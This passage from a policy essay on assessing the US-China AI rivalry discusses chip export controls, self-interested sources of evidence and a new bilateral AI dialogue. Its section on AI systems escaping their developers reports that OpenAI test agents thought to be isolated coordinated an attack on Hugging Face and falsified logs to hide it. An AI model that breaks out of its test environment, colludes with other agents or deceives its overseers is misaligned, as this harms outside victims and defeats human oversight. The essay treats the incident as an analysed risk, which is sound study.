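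Nobody can measure the delay directly, since that would require knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls. IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead, based on a 16-to-1 American advantage in computing power, gives a rough sense of its size. American companies would have had some advantage without the controls because they spend much more. If that advantage had been 4 to 1, a figure made up for illustration, the controls would account for half of the 13 months. That falls to about three months once Chinese laboratories recover half of it through distillation. If Chinese companies would otherwise have matched American ones in computing power, the controls would account for the whole lead that remains after distillation, which is six or seven months.

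The evidence of what the controls led China to do is clearer. In June 2024 Xi Jinping complained that foreigners controlled key technologies and told scientists to work with a new sense of urgency. Cities and state companies followed. Even Moutai, a state-owned maker of the liquor *baijiu*, set up two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. Xi had wanted self-reliance before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of this, but they gave people who wanted money for chips a good argument. An analyst estimating the burden of China's AI program would have to decide how much of Moutai's money to count.

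China also seems less willing to depend on American chips, even when it can get them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying the Chinese were "probably many years behind." If so, the controls have preserved a long lead. But Bessent was defending the policy, and he was referring to China's ability to make chips, not to its AI models, which are only months behind.

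Chinese companies also found ways around the controls, including renting American chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted such rentals. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has asymmetric advantages of its own, such as its control of rare earths, and American officials had spent the September summit trying to restore rare earth supplies.

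American officials have not agreed on what the controls are for. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, which would keep China behind without cutting it off. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends adjusting the controls and increasing support for American open models, because China is gaining influence abroad by giving its models away.

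A favorable cost-exchange ratio would be even less comforting in an AI rivalry than it was with bombers. Soviet radars did not threaten Americans, but a Chinese factory that makes chips for hospitals can also make them for missile targeting.

The controls also make American reassurances harder to believe. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as denying that the United States wanted to strangle China or change its regime. He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. Colby thinks Chinese officials understand that the Americans "are not trying to put their hands around our throats." Two weeks earlier, however, his government had issued a rule closing off another of China's sources of computing power. A Chinese analyst who assumed the worst could easily disregard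 the speech and judge American intentions by the rule, though an American may see no contradiction between the two.

### Who supplies the evidence

Some of the people who warn about China make money from the response. Wang, one of the three who proposed mutual sabotage, attended Trump's 2025 inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war." Wang's company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Transformer describes many similar cases. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

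Companies also use the race to fight regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California safety bill would let China take the lead in AI. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, using it to justify requests such as faster data center construction and looser copyright rules.

The Air Force had similar reasons to see 1,000 Soviet missiles in 1961. An assessor could check that claim against satellite photographs, but much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues say that to judge whether AI research is speeding itself up, they most need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders lack good data on all three. One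 of the two estimates of a four-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic, which sells models and campaigns for tighter chip controls.

The companies' interests differ, and an assessor can use that. Anthropic warns that China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided. A claim deserves more trust when it hurts whoever makes it, as it would if Nvidia admitted that its chips had greatly helped the Chinese military. It also deserves more trust if rivals can check it. British and American government testers gave a less flattering account of Kimi K3 than its maker had, and they could also test American companies' claims about themselves.

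Critics of the race have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and also supported CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. These ties don't discredit Transformer's reporting, just as Pentagon contracts don't prove that Wang is wrong about China. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. That warning helps Meta's business less than talk of a race does, though it may still help Meta look responsible.

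Net assessment makes the problem of interested sources worse in one respect, because it requires detailed information about one's own side. Marshall's office had to ask the military services for unflattering data, and a modern office would have to ask a handful of companies that worry about competitors, investors and lawyers. Unless those companies had a legal duty to report and someone audited their answers, the American half of the comparison could consist mostly of marketing claims.

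### AI systems that escape their developers

Wang's November warning is about a danger that an ordinary balance leaves out. A table comparing American and Chinese AI would list a very capable hacking model as an advantage for the country that had it, but in July 2026 such a model attacked a company in its own country.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents tried to hide their actions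 by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

The timing would matter in a crisis between governments. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry during a dispute over Taiwan, officials in Beijing would have had a week to decide whether the United States was attacking them, and nobody in Washington could have given them an honest explanation.

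Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every other state. The country with the best models will usually be the first to build one that its developers can't control, so extending its lead may bring that loss of control sooner. This risk also gives a frightened rival a second reason for sabotage, since China could see both American success and an American accident as threats to its survival.

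An assessor could include this danger in a net assessment without changing the method. Marshall's format already had a place for uncertainties, and a war game could start with a break-in that neither government had ordered. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error might start or prolong a war. But unless someone asks for that work, an office told to find out who is ahead has no particular reason to study an accident that leaves both countries worse off.

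### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss this shared danger. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China had confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments announced the dialogue, another exchange planned for November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which were nearly the same except that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue."

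InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. In the Hugging Face case, no one could have explained the incident over a hotline until OpenAI had an explanation.

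Bessent set out a fuller agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

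The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the summit, but he had also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two militaries had more practical talks. Officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

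Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the US-China relationship can support much more than the September summit achieved. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give anything away. If he is right, accurately estimating that the gap is small makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. A channel for reporting incidents requires smaller concessions, because neither government has to give up a model or a chip to report an accident.

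### When alarm should fall and when it should rise

Net assessment is most likely to reduce alarm when the alarm depends on something nobody has observed, such as a secret Chinese model that has overtaken every American one. It should also reduce alarm when research speeds up slowly, when both countries share most improvements, and when a lead takes years to affect a military. Based on evidence from 2026, the first two of these last three conditions probably hold, though perhaps not for long. The third seems a fairly safe assumption for shipbuilding, but less so for hacking.

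Officials must also be willing to pass up some opportunities. If they treat every finding that China is weaker than it looked as a reason to press on that weakness, the assessment will calm Washington but frighten Beijing. China would probably respond, and Washington would then have real grounds for alarm in a later assessment.

Some findings should cause more alarm. One would be clear evidence that each gain in AI ability raised research productivity by more than 15 percent, especially if one country's laboratories had stopped sharing what they learned. Another would be Chinese leaders moving most of their chips into one secret project. Progress in using AI to find submarines or mobile missile launchers would be dangerous whichever country made it, because the other might doubt that it could still retaliate.

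More incidents like the one in July would also justify alarm, but they would not show that China had become more hostile or more capable. An official who responded by speeding up American development would be treating an accident as a Chinese advance. It would make more sense to slow the most dangerous tests until developers can contain them, and to get the incident channel working before either government needs it.
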